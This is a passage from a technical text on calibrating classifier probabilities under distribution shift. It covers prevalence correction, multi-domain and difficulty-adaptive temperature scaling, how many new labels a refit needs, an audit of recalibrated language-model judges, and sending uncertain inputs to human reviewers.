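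An error in the estimated prevalence carries over to every output between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the corrected output and $\pi'$ the new prevalence, then

$$\frac{dp}{d\pi'} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\pi'(1-\pi')}.$$

At a prevalence of 0.10, where the hospital's corrected output is 0.31, a small error in the prevalence changes the output by about 2.4 times as much, so an error of 0.02 changes it by almost 0.05. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, the prevalence estimate from block counts has a standard error of 0.023. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.055 to 0.145, which gives corrected outputs from 0.19 to 0.40. The correction is especially sensitive for rare classes because $\pi'(1-\pi')$ is small.

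*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) presents an estimator of calibration error that uses labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs. The estimator could help a user choose between calibrators, but it also requires pure label shift and no new classes.

### Several known domains

A team with labelled data from several hospitals, cameras or laboratories can learn how the right correction varies between them. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fit a separate temperature for each known domain, then use linear regression to predict the temperature from the network's features for an input. The method can therefore predict a temperature for a new input without knowing its domain or having earlier data from that domain.

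On microscope images of cells, Yu and colleagues calibrated a ResNeXt-50 network on four experiments and tested it on 14 others. The average ECE per experiment was 20.7 points without calibration, 11.8 with a single temperature and 5.1 with predicted temperatures. Compared with a single temperature, predicted temperatures lowered ECE only from 10.8 to 9.8 for a landmark-recognition network and from 4.0 to 3.9 for a vision transformer on damaged ImageNet photographs.

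Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when a new domain is close to one or more of the known ones. When the new domain is far from all of them, a linear prediction of the temperature can be badly wrong. The predicted temperature can even be near zero, which pushes the classifier's confidence close to 1, or negative, which reverses the order of the classes.

### A rough idea of difficulty

In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) attribute calibration failures under shift to the difficulty of the data, which they define as the ratio of wrong to correct predictions. Wrong predictions have a much higher log loss, so their share strongly affects the fitted calibrator. When they changed this share in the calibration set, calibration on ordinary test images got worse as the gap in difficulty between the two sets grew.

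Their method fits one calibrator on the ordinary calibration set and another on a hard version of it. The hard set keeps all the wrong predictions but only a tenth as many correct ones, which gives an accuracy of 9%. The method then mixes the two calibrators' logits, giving the ordinary calibrator the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new data}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration set}}.$$

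For temperature scaling, the result is a single temperature $T$ with $1/T = \alpha/T_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)/T_{\text{hard}}$. If $T_{\text{easy}}$ is 1.2, $T_{\text{hard}}$ is 4, and average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, then $\alpha$ is 0.75 and $T$ is 1.45.

With a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, the method improved calibration in 15 of 18 combinations of calibrator and shifted test set. On black-and-white sketches, it lowered the ECE of temperature scaling from 15.8 to 10.4 points and that of a spline from 19.6 to 6.9. It hardly changed calibration on ordinary images. On photographs selected because a similar network misclassified them, the spline's ECE was still 31.1 points, down from 45.4.

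The weight $\alpha$ depends on confidence, which often falls too little under shift. For the unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25, $\alpha$ would be 0.88, even though accuracy dropped by 30 points. Difficulty also doesn't explain every failure. On the hospital ward, accuracy and average confidence haven't changed, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the method would leave the wrong outputs unchanged.

### A few new labels

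A small number of labels from the new data can replace many of these assumptions. The number needed depends on how much of the map a team wants to refit. With $n$ labels, an observed rate near 0.8 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.16/n}$, which is 0.10 for 16 labels and 0.05 for 64. The table uses 0.05 as the target standard error. For isotonic regression, it also uses an assumed top block that has a rate of 0.8 and contains 7% of the inputs.

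| Correction | Labels needed | Error it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Refit one temperature | About 64, if confidence is near 0.8 | All outputs too high or all too low |
| Shift all logits by one amount | About 64, if outputs are near 0.8 | Outputs too extreme in both directions |
| Refit all isotonic blocks | About 64 in the top block, or 900 chosen at random | A higher score that now means a lower rate |

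The one-parameter corrections need few labels because every label contributes to the same estimate, but the parameter has to match the type of miscalibration. On the hospital ward, the best temperature stays at exactly 1 however many labels the hospital collects, because accuracy still matches confidence. Shifting the logits by −2.2 corrects both outputs. If a classifier is instead overconfident about both positives and negatives, changing the temperature helps but shifting the logits doesn't. The signed errors in each block show which case applies.

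Isotonic regression can correct both kinds of error, but refitting it on 16 labels would be risky because a single label could determine whether the top output is 1. Until more labels arrive, it is safer to keep the old blocks and shift them as a group.

### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab compared several of these corrections in their study of language models that judge answers. They tested the eight small open models already described and five other judges, including one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two other small models wrote the answers. When a subject area served as the new data, they recalibrated on 16 of its 40 labelled answers and tested on the rest.

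The table covers the eight small judges, with 448 transfers for each source of answers. It gives the average change in Brier score relative to the judges' raw scores and the share of transfers in which calibration made the Brier score worse.

| Calibrator | Change, first source | Made worse | Change, second source | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, old area | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
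| Platt, old area | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Isotonic, old area | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
| Temperature, seven other areas | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Platt with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% | −0.067 | 23% |
| Platt with EM correction for prevalence | +0.023 | 49% | +0.043 | 59% |
| Temperature, 16 new labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt, 16 new labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

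Sixteen new labels gave the best average result with both sources, though the 95% intervals for the three temperature methods overlap heavily. On the first source, the best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw scores to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Much of the benefit probably came from moving confident but unreliable scores towards 0.5.

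Platt scaling transferred less well, probably because its intercept carries over the old area's share of correct answers. In 20% of the fits on old areas, its slope was almost zero, so it gave nearly the same probability to every answer.

To find out why importance weighting did nothing, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the judges' records:

- Under a covariate shift that Platt scaling couldn't handle by itself, estimated weights lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as the true weights (0.257).
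- Under a mild covariate shift, weighting made no real difference, because the unweighted calibrator already coped.
- Under pure label shift, the EM correction lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.214, and the true class ratio lowered it to 0.173.
- When only the labels' probabilities changed, no method helped.

So the weighting code worked when its assumptions held. On the real transfers, the domain classifier separated old and new questions almost perfectly, but the weights were nearly equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. The weighted fit was therefore the same as the ordinary one. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the old and new questions had almost no overlap in the word-based features used, and they make no claim about other features. The harm from the EM correction suggests that the real shifts weren't pure label shift either.

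Better judges had less to gain from refitting. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from the old area made the Brier score worse in 55% of transfers, while refitting it on 16 new labels improved the score by 0.118 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but it was only one judge. The study didn't test how badly isotonic regression would do if refitted on new labels.

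### Sending inputs to a person

If none of these assumptions is plausible and no new labels are available, the system can withhold its probability and pass the input to a person. Suppose a human check has a loss of 0.15 and a wrong decision has a loss of 1. The system should then act only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.15. If the calibrator returns 0.90 where the true rate is 0.80, the expected loss from acting appears to be 0.10, so the system acts, but the actual expected loss is 0.20. The confidence threshold therefore can't protect against the calibrator's failure, and abstention must also depend on another signal, such as a missing field or an unusual feature distance.

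Such checks require many reviews per unusual input found when unusual inputs are rare. With the feature-distance cutoff from the earlier example, reviewers would check about nine flagged inputs for each unusual one they found, and the cutoff would still miss 40% of the unusual ones. This is worthwhile only if catching an unusual input saves more than about nine times the cost of a review. Flagging applicants with a missing debt field would take far fewer reviews per unusual input found, because it picks out exactly the applicants whose scores are in doubt.

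Recalibration can also increase the number of inputs that need human review. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted an answer if the judge's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, with a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other areas lowered the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728.

Human review produces new labels if someone records the true outcomes. These labels come only from the inputs that the system sent to reviewers, so they don't show whether the calibrator still works on the others. To check that, the team also has to label a random sample of the inputs that weren't sent for review.
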